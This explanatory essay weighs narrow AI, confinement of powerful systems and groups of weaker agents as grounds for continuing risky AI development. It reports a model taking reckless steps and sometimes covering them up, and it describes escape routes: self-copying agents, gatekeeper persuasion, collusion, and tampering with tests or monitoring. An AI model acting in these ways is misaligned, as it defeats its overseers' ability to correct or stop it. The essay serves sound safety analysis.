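# Narrow AI, confinement and groups of weaker agents as reasons to go ahead with risky AI development

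## What the developer has to decide, and the terms used

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes conclude that a system they have made or plan to make could do serious damage if it ran without limits. People could misuse it, or it could act in ways its developers did not intend and could no longer stop. The company can then give up the project or go ahead under a restriction that it believes reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Three common restrictions are limiting what the system is able to do (often called "narrow AI"), confining it so that it can affect the world only through a few channels, and using many weaker AI systems in place of one strong one.

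### Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to make a decision of this kind early in 2026. While it was training Claude Mythos Preview, early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. Until then, the company had let its staff use a new model as soon as the routine checks during training came out well. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company kept the model away from tools that would let it act on company computers, and a team spent 24 hours running about a dozen quick assessments. The company worried that a model with unwanted aims might do damage from the inside. The team found no evidence of coherent unwanted aims and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February.

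The review did not catch the worst of the model's later behavior. During internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task and in rare cases covered up what it had done. Anthropic adjusted the training and judged the final version greatly improved, but not free of the tendency. Meanwhile, testing had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic decided against general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, which may use the model only for cybersecurity work.

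Two months later Anthropic released a successor to the public as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems screen requests and pass most of those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can use the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, without some of these safeguards. The company has kept this arrangement for the current versions, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

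In this case, Anthropic had to decide separately whether to continue training the model, let staff use it, share it with partners and sell it to everyone. Restricting its release could not prevent harm the model might do inside the company beforehand, and the limits on access mostly addressed misuse by people. To guard against the model's own conduct, Anthropic relied on further training, monitoring, and urging partners not to use the model where a reckless act could do harm that is hard to reverse. People who propose narrow AI, confinement or groups of weaker agents want a restriction that is itself effective against the system's own conduct, starting from an early stage.

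### Agents, AGI, superintelligence and what can go wrong

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, for example by running programs and editing files. When the payments company Stripe tried out Fable 5, the model made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe said this would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. An agent's mistake may already be in the files before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless somebody follows it.

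*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. For example, a single system could do the work of a tax accountant and a patent lawyer, and could then learn another desk job roughly as a new employee does. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, described it as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from that description. A superintelligence would be as far ahead of people in science, programming, strategy and persuasion as chess programs already are of the world champion in chess.

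*Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not tell from a perfect training record which of the two the agent had learned. Misalignment can also arise because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In another experiment cited in the report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

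*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the active form, the system works against its overseers. For example, a firm might switch off an agent that manages its servers and then discover copies of the agent running on machines the firm cannot reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts a passive form, in which people cede control themselves. A bank might hand over one lending decision after another until none of its staff could take them back.

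*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scale with three degrees of severity. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to end, a "bounded" loss of control does severe harm but people can still interrupt it, and a "strict" loss of control does severe harm and is very hard to end. The paper reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but comes largely from artificial settings. The rating is not a probability. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, thought that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Both judgments rest on evidence from before the incidents of 2026.

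Misalignment and loss of control are separate failures. The proposals depend on this distinction, because a developer who cannot be sure of a system's aims can still try to arrange things so that bad aims do little harm. Uuk and colleagues write that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that a misaligned one might still be under control if the safety measures around it were good enough. Circumstances also matter, and Bengio and colleagues list the importance of the systems an AI works with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, whatever their aims.

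### Controlling what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorted the possible answers to this problem into two families. *Capability control* limits what an AI can do. *Motivation selection* shapes what it wants, for example by building in ethical rules or by teaching it to keep within modest bounds. He listed four main kinds of capability control, which Alfonseca and colleagues set out in a table and which a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, explains at more length:

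- **Boxing** keeps contact between the system and the outside world to a minimum, physically and in the information that passes in and out. Some contact has to remain, or the system is of no use.
- **Incentives** arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own aims. Humans might control a reward it seeks, or other agents might punish bad behaviour.
- **Stunting** holds down the system's abilities, for instance with slower hardware or less data. A strong system may still infer a good deal from the little it gets.
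- **Tripwires** are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses some line in its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing.

The expected harm from a system is roughly *p* × *q* × *D*, where *p* is the probability that it attempts something harmful, *q* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage if it does. The two families differ in which of these terms they target. Motivation selection targets *p*, while boxing, stunting and tripwires target *q* and *D*. Incentives are harder to classify, because they lower *p* without changing the system's aims.

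The formula also explains how a better-aligned model can pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos the best-aligned model it had released by nearly every measure, but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up much more dangerous climbs. In the terms above, *p* had fallen, but *q* and *D* had risen by more. A developer can therefore be fairly pleased with a model's training and still want to restrict it.

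The three proposals are mainly capability control, though of different kinds. Narrow AI is a form of stunting, in which the developer limits the system's knowledge, skills, range or autonomy. This is *capability restriction*, a narrower idea than Bostrom's capability control, which also includes boxing. *Tool AI*, which gives information or performs a set function and does not act on goals of its own, is a type of narrow AI. An *oracle*, a system allowed only to answer questions, is on the border between narrow AI and confinement because its answers are its only channel to the world. *Confinement* is another name for boxing, and developers can add tripwires to it.

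The proposal to use many weaker agents combines stunting with incentives. Each agent stays below general human-level ability, and the agents check one another. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for the incentive half in posts that *Superintelligence 13* summarises. He thinks people trust their neighbours because they all live under the same institutions, not because they have confirmed that they share the same values. A population of AIs might keep the peace among themselves in the same way.

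John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's book for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, stresses that on Bostrom's account any method of control has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose one afterwards. The reading-group guide says that capability control, even when it works, may only stall a powerful system while somebody less careful builds an unrestricted one that overtakes it. But it reasonably allows that a restricted system might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

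### The argument the proposals share

Different as they are, the case for each proposal has the same shape.

1. Without a restriction, the system would be too risky to build, test or release.
2. The restriction closes the routes by which the system could cause a disaster.
3. The restricted system is still valuable enough to be worth having.
4. The developer, and anyone else who controls the system, will keep the restriction in place.
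5. So it is acceptable to go ahead.

Statements 1 to 4 are premises, and the disputes about narrow AI, confinement and groups of weaker agents are each about one of them. Premise 1 is mostly undisputed, since a developer who rejected it would see no need for a restriction.

Most of the technical difficulty lies in premise 2, which requires something different in each case. A narrow system must lack, and continue to lack, the abilities needed to cause a disaster. People must be able to keep a confined system from interacting with the world and from persuading them to let it out, two requirements that the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* poses as questions. With many weak agents, each agent must be unable to cause the disaster alone, and the group must be unable to cause it together, whether by accident or through *collusion*, meaning cooperation against the intentions of the people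 who run them.

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the most secure containment could make an AI useless, defeating the purpose of building it. A defender of confinement can easily make the honest mistake of picturing a sealed box when arguing that confinement is safe and a box with an internet connection when arguing that it is useful. The argument works only if all its premises are true of the same restriction.

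Premise 4 is about people and companies more than machines. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos-class models, but after about two months it replaced that limit, for the public version, with one on which requests the model would answer. Anthropic had said at the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards, so the change broke no promise. But the restriction judged adequate in April was no longer the one in force in June, and premise 2 had to be argued again for the new one.

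### Three meanings of "acceptable"

People on the same side of the debate use the word "acceptable" in the conclusion differently. In one sense, a risk is acceptable if it falls below a fixed level. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established safety-critical industries work this way and have explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. AI developers more often set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds serve as a proxy for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be.

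In the second sense, a risk is acceptable if it is no worse than what would happen anyway. Many AI organisations now assess "marginal risk", the difference a system makes relative to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. In the third sense, a risk is acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. Anthropic used this sense when it wrote that the positive potential of Mythos Preview, especially in defending computer systems, was "sufficient to justify the seemingly-manageable risks".

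One system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a restricted system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and a rival is about to launch an unrestricted system that carries a 1 in 100 chance. The restricted system fails if the limit is fixed at 1 in 10,000. It compares well with the rival's system only if launching it would keep that system off the market, because otherwise the world carries both risks. Whether its benefits outweigh its risk depends on how large they are and, many would add, on whether the people who bear the risk had any say.

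There is also no settled view of which test to use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of widely agreed criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for promising to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level, and for offering no criterion at all for misalignment.

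What a critic has to prove depends on the test chosen. If the developer promised to keep risk below a fixed level, showing that a box leaks may be enough. If the developer claims only to be safer than its competitors, it can admit the leak and carry on, and the critic then has to argue about what the competitors would have done. If the developer appeals to benefits, the critic has to show that the harm from the leak outweighs the system's benefits, or that a safer system could have delivered most of them.

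## The case for restricting what an AI system can do

Supporters of narrow AI believe a safer kind of system could deliver most of what people hope to gain from advanced AI. If they are right, a developer gives up little by restricting what it builds. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and intends to build such systems, makes this case in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). So does *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prohibit the riskier alternative. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

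### Humanist superintelligence at Microsoft

In 2023, before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI and spoke of the need to "contain" it, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). When he joined, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. After those terms changed in late 2025, he formed a team to work toward what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

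Suleyman has in mind a series of very capable systems, each built for a particular problem and mostly limited to one domain, with real restrictions on autonomy. His main example is medicine. Each issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* includes a hard case for readers to diagnose. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 85% of these cases right, while doctors got about 20% right and ordered more expensive tests. The doctors worked without search engines, reference works or colleagues, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. A hospital with few specialists could gain a great deal from a system that is only allowed to diagnose patients. Suleyman expects domain-specific systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general one.

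Suleyman would also decide on a system's limits first, before anyone knows whether it deserves trust. He describes this order as "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating". Developers usually, by contrast, build the most capable model they can, test it, and add safeguards where the tests go badly, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Suleyman doesn't think setting limits first has to be slow, and he told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us".

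Suleyman admits that nobody he has met in laboratories, safety research or policy has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Every company and government would have to keep it contained permanently. The Hans India's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control* quotes him calling the pursuit of such a system an "anti-goal". Because nobody knows how to contain an unrestricted superintelligence, he would rather build something that needs less containment.

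He still lists containment among the basics that a humanist system must have. He also wavers over how much the restriction achieves. In one passage he says his approach delivers the benefits of AI without the uncontrollable risks, and in another he only hopes that it "can avoid some of the risks". The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and a good result from one medical system hardly supports the stronger one.

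It is also unclear how narrow these systems are. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains that MAI-DxO steers general-purpose language models through a diagnostic procedure, and that it did best with OpenAI's o3. The application is narrow, but the underlying model can also write software and discuss tax law. Suleyman's plans include an AI companion that helps everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which is a very broad purpose. On the website that hosts its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI advertises one model for complex reasoning and another that works as a coding agent. The ability to program is useful in many domains, as Suleyman says in Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026): "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems."

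Microsoft published a draft of the code of conduct in September 2026 and intends the final version to guide its models from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main rules. Models must stay within the bounds that operators set, and may not expand their own goals or resist correction or shutdown. Any AI system they delegate work to must observe limits at least as strict. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model must also treat a breach of the rules as a failure, because AI systems can take dangerous steps to finish a task.

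Most of these are rules about conduct. In Bostrom's terms they belong to motivation selection, since a model that follows the code may be able to write an attack program but refuse to. A diagnostic system that had never learned to program could not write one, whether or not its training had instilled the right aims. Microsoft can pursue both kinds of safety, but the argument for narrow AI supports only the kind that comes from limiting what a system is able to do.

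### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre is more precise about which systems need restricting. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and treats each of the three properties as a matter of degree. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. People have all three, which lets them do things a chess program cannot, such as run a company. Aguirre thinks the most acute dangers come from systems that have high levels of all three.

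| Properties present at a high level | Example | How Aguirre would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic systems |
| Generality | A small language model | Among the least problematic systems |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Among the least problematic systems |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car | Existing regulation, ordinary liability |
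| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability | Lower liability |
| Generality and intelligence | An expert system that only answers questions | Ordinary liability if it is largely incapable of acting |
| All three | Full AGI | Strict liability, and no development without strong guarantees |

To escape human control, an AI system would need autonomy, generality and capability together. It would need autonomy to take steps that nobody requested, and generality to work in areas far from its assigned task, such as finance, computer security and persuasion. It would also have to be capable enough to beat the people trying to stop it. A system that lacked any one of these properties would fail, so a developer who can reliably limit one of them doesn't need to worry as much about the other two.

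This reasoning applies to harm from the system's own actions. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal can supply the autonomy that the system lacks. Aguirre therefore makes an exception for expert virology systems, which he says should probably face stricter regulation even if they are narrow and passive.

He is also cautious about systems with two of the three properties. They have wider uses than systems with one, but they carry more risk and "will require major efforts to manage". He compares such a system to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not inherently unsafe, and full AGI to a pet tiger. Under his legal proposal, developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. They could escape this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they have good enough guarantees of control.

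Aguirre acknowledges that the properties are hard to separate. If developers push hard on one, the others tend to increase too. In particular, a very general and very intelligent system may be easy to make autonomous. It is therefore easier to define the category of "smart but passive" systems in his scheme than to keep a system in it.

### AlphaFold as the model case

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, is the favorite example of supporters of narrow AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and much of what it does in the body depends on that shape. Working out a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins freely available, and two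 of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold is far better than any person at predicting protein structures, since no biologist can look at a long sequence and write down the coordinates of the folded protein. But it has almost no generality and no autonomy. It runs when somebody submits a sequence and then stops. If its training had gone badly wrong, it would produce incorrect structures, and some laboratories would waste time and money on them until experiments eventually exposed the errors. Incorrect structures could not amount to a plan for taking over a data center, so misalignment would only make AlphaFold worse at predicting structures.

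Aguirre distinguishes narrow from general systems by what people can predict about them. A narrow system's results may be surprising, but its scope and behavior aren't. A chess program may find a move that no human would, but it only plays chess. General systems can surprise their makers in all three respects. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, and because text records people doing thousands of different things, the model picked up abilities that its trainers had not planned. AlphaFold's training data consists of protein structures, which contain no comparable range of activities.

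AlphaFold also took little computation to train. By Aguirre's figures, it used about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 1/100,000 of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. A government could therefore set a tight limit on computing power and still allow a great many systems like AlphaFold.

AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be superhuman without threatening human control, but it doesn't show that most important problems have a narrow solution. DeepMind could draw on a large public archive of protein structures that scientists had already determined by experiment, and it could score each prediction by comparing it with the real shape. Aguirre thinks developers could construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task and train a narrow system to beat people at it. This may well be true, but a lot of valuable work is neither discrete nor well defined. He gives the example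 of driving, which seems narrow. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but making it reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world beyond driving, such as that a child may follow a ball into the street.

### Ways of restricting a system

Developers have several ways to hold a system below the dangerous combination, and each is meant to close a different route to harm.

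**Narrow training**, the method used for AlphaFold, means training a system on one task or family of tasks so that it never acquires the skills it would need to cause trouble elsewhere. Aguirre also suggests a compromise, in which a developer with a fixed computing budget would use about half of it on general training and the rest on making the system superhuman in a few fields. The general training would provide the background knowledge that a driver or doctor needs, but it would also give the system some ability at nearly everything, unlike AlphaFold.

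**Withholding knowledge** is more selective. A developer removes certain material from the training data, or tries to erase it from the model afterwards. For example, a general science assistant might know ordinary biology but lack the specialist literature on dangerous viruses. This is meant to keep that expertise from both malicious users and the system itself. It does nothing about other kinds of harm, so the developer has to guess in advance which knowledge is dangerous. That may be fairly easy in biology, but it is harder in computer security because a flaw that a program finds in order to repair it is also one that somebody could exploit.

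**Answering without acting** leaves the system's knowledge intact and takes away its hands, so that people decide what to do with its output. But somebody who carries out a long plan without understanding it is hardly exercising control. Aguirre therefore considers question-answering systems that would shy away from "action-oriented questions". Such a system might explain how an electricity grid fails and decline to write the operator's instructions for the next six hours. (Confinement adds limits on the channel through which the answers pass.)

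**Short planning horizons** are meant to prevent long schemes. Aguirre mentions "myopic" systems, which developers deliberately leave poor at planning. Gaining control of anything important takes many steps, most of which bring no benefit until later. A system that weighs only the result of its current step has no reason to collect money or passwords for use next month.

Errors used to limit the length of the tasks agents could complete. If each step of a task succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. But agents now get through very long tasks, as Stripe found with Fable 5, so a developer who wants to restrict an agent to short tasks has to do so deliberately. That would be expensive, because long tasks are a large part of what customers want agents for.

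**Limits on computing power** don't require the developer to know which abilities are dangerous. Aguirre proposes that governments cap the total computation behind a model's output at 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4, to prevent a system from becoming too powerful. He would also cap a model's running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, to prevent it from thinking and acting too fast for people to follow.

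A rough calculation from Aguirre's figures suggests that the speed limit would hold a model to about human speed on reasoning puzzles but let it write ordinary text far faster than a person. OpenAI's o3 used roughly 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed with that method takes around 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the proposed limit. Generating ordinary text at a human pace takes only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a model under the same limit could write 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person. Aguirre calls the tool "somewhat blunt" because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He also expects that better algorithms would force governments to keep lowering the limit. Its main advantages are that inspectors can measure computation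 and that only a handful of companies make the chips.

For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee as well as a sensible design. The guarantee would give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. One way to get it would be to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Doing this for a large neural network is much more ambitious, and until somebody succeeds, the claim that a restriction "closes" a route will usually rest on judgment.

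### Tool AI and Scientist AI

The idea of a powerful AI that only advises people is older than the current technology. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organization that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. He thought its researchers had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, but doesn't control the car. The driver can look at the alternatives or ignore them all.

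Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI could work as a tool. Both a tool and an agent would calculate which action best achieves some objective, given the available data. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would report the calculation in a form people could understand, including the recommended action, its likely consequences and other good options. The user could examine a strange recommendation, change the objective and try again, losing only time. On this view, developers don't have to specify human values perfectly before they switch the machine on, because a poor specification leads to bad advice instead of a bad act. Karnofsky also believed that most software already worked this way, so a developer would have to go out of its way to build an agent. That was a fair description of software in 2012, but the leading companies now sell agents, and a developer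 would have to make a deliberate choice to build a tool instead.

Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, for any AI that remains under meaningful human control. This includes general assistants at around human level and even agents, provided guarantees limit what they can do. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's argument need not accept Aguirre's, because a limited agent can still act before anyone reads its advice.

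Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, has the most developed recent version of the stricter idea. He and his colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and call it "Scientist AI". One part of the system would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the answer should reflect both instead of confidently choosing one.

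Bengio wants to start afresh because he distrusts the usual training methods. Developers first train language models to imitate what people write, and people have goals, including self-preservation. They then reward the models for answers that people like, which can encourage flattery and deceit. A Scientist AI's objective would instead be to explain and predict the world. If somebody writes that a drug works, the system should treat this as a fact about what somebody wrote and look for the best explanation. The drug might work, or the writer might be selling it. Such a system would have no goals to pursue in the world, and so no motive to slant its answers.

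The proposal restricts a Scientist AI's agency but little else. The system could be as general and intelligent as its developers could make it, so it would have two of Aguirre's three properties. Bengio hopes it would speed up research and help people work out how to build more advanced AI safely. It might also serve as a check on agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to do harm.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from donors, to develop the idea. It planned to start from freely available models, demonstrate the method on a small scale, and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading commercial systems. In January 2026 he told Fortune that the work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. His optimism is encouraging because he has been so worried, but it is weaker evidence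 than a working system at full scale. AlphaFold already exists, but it is narrow. A Scientist AI is supposed to be fully general and still have no aims of its own, and that combination is what most needs demonstrating.

### What a developer expects to keep

Restricting an AI system will appeal to a developer only if the restricted system is still worth building. Aguirre thinks it is, and writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He argues that existing models are powerful and that people have barely begun to use them. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Many of the best systems for particular tasks, such as recognizing speech or modeling physical processes, are already narrow. Aguirre also argues that physicists don't need an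 artificial nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because science already has plenty of human experts who would like better instruments.

Companies also have more ordinary business reasons to build narrow systems. Small specialized models cost less to run, and companies were already producing them from larger ones when Aguirre wrote. A firm that sells a diagnostic system can say what the product is supposed to do, test it on cases with known answers, and show the results to a hospital or a regulator. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a general agent. If governments adopted Aguirre's liability rules, the narrow product would also be much cheaper to insure.

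Aguirre accepts that some benefits would arrive later, including cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that if people wait and AGI turns out to be both necessary and safe, they can still build it and almost everyone will get the benefits, whereas if they rush and lose control, they can't go back. This is a strong argument for a civilization as a whole, but it is less comforting to someone with a disease that a faster program would have cured. A single company may also doubt that its rivals will wait.

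The case is weakest on commercial value. Aguirre himself says companies are racing toward AGI because it could capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by automating human labor. A system that replaces a whole radiology department earns far more than a tool that helps a radiologist read scans faster, but it needs the breadth and independence that the restriction takes away. The restriction will therefore look much less costly to a company that sells diagnostic software than to one whose investors expect it to automate office work. Aguirre would be glad for companies to forgo the larger earnings. He cites research by the economist Anton Korinek and others which found that wages rise with productivity as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much.

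## The case for confining a powerful AI system

A developer who builds narrow AI gives up breadth or independence, and probably much revenue. Confinement seems more attractive because the system keeps all its abilities and the developer limits only what it can reach. The system might be superb at programming, chemistry and strategy, but it would run on computers with no outside connection, and a few people would read its output. In the formula for expected harm, the developer accepts that *p* is unknown and tries to reduce *q*, the probability that a harmful attempt succeeds. Nobody has a reliable way to check a system's aims, but engineers have worked for more than fifty years on running programs they don't trust.

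### From leaky programs to oracles

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the basic problem of running somebody else's program on private data. A firm might use an outside supplier's program to work out its taxes. The program could get the taxes wrong, or it could secretly pass the firm's accounts to the supplier. Wrong answers leave evidence, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson therefore looked for a way to confine any program, however dishonest its author, so that it could not leak data. He accepted that a program written to leak data might stop working under the restrictions.

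He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. *Storage channels* are files or memory that the program can write and its owner can read later. *Legitimate channels* carry information that the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill, whose amount could encode some of the customer's data. A standard form of bill would cut that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, but eliminating it would take more drastic measures. *Covert channels* are side effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the machine.

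Barring the program from calling any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even a routine request to the operating system can carry a message. He proposed letting it call other programs if the customer either trusted them or confined them too. The customer would also fix the bill in advance, as companies do with purchase orders. If closing a covert channel took too many resources, the customer could instead limit how much information it carried. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so his method works only if the engineers have thought of all the important ones.

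A customer who has cut off a program's channels does not need to predict what the program will do. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can make such predictions correctly in every case, although *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs.

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the confinement problem to AI. He proposed a protocol for more secure confinement that "might delay" the harm from superintelligence while people enjoyed the benefits. He was taking up a question from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because people have to learn something from the system to benefit from it.

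AI also changes Lampson's problem. The firm with the tax program could safely read everything the program produced, and only had to stop outsiders from reading it. But a superintelligence might deceive the person who reads its answers. The legitimate channel, which has to stay open, then becomes the most dangerous one.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom addressed this difficulty in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which examines oracles. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why an oracle is worth boxing even though it might persuade someone to release it, as a person playing the AI had managed in role-plays. A good physical box leaves persuasion as the only escape route, whereas an AI with access to a factory would have countless others.

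A safe oracle should also be much easier to specify than a safe AI that acts by itself. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to follow their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper formalises this with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values need a much longer description than the oracle's job, so by this measure the safe oracle is easier to specify by many orders of magnitude. The paper cautions against taking this too literally. That caution is justified, because a short specification may still be hard to train into a system. The paper also acknowledges that an oracle's owners could use it in selfish or destructive ways, which agreement about what makes it safe would not prevent.

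The paper concludes that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs" but "not particularly safe" in themselves, so its case for them depends on the precautions developers add.

### The layers of a box

Physical isolation is the most basic precaution. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a metal cage that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker, with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The system has no robot arms and little or no control over anything with moving parts. Crude barriers are the most dependable, because a superintelligence might get past an elaborate electronic lock but can't break through a wall without limbs.

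A large AI system runs on many computers at once. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) therefore expected developers to use an *air gap*, connecting the machines in one data center to each other but not to the internet. Inside it, developers can run the system in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment in which its actions are meant to have no outside effect. An air gap alone does not stop a system from tampering with its own tests, the software that monitors it or the hardware it runs on. Software barriers alone are not enough either, because researchers had recently found critical flaws in every major sandboxing product that Babcock and his co-authors looked at.

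A third measure is to limit the system's output. An oracle might answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and it would then need much longer to manipulate anyone. Developers can also reset the system after every run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan. Lampson similarly required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. People can also test a random selection of the answers, according to the oracle papers.

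The last layer consists of rules for the people who read the output. Only a few people need to deal with the system directly, so a company can screen and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues worry about staff who make mistakes under stress, an employee who frees the system out of conviction, and outside spies. They also worry about people who don't know they are part of the confinement, such as a technician who plugs in the wrong device and may not realize that it matters. One sensible rule is that nobody who reads the answers should be able to loosen the confinement.

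These layers should overlap and be of different kinds, so that a flaw in one does not let the system escape. Developers can also add tripwires to catch a system that gets through an inner layer. Turchin (2021) proposes a similar series of defenses based on safety engineering at nuclear power plants. He presents confinement as an additional measure because he thinks it is a poor solution by itself.

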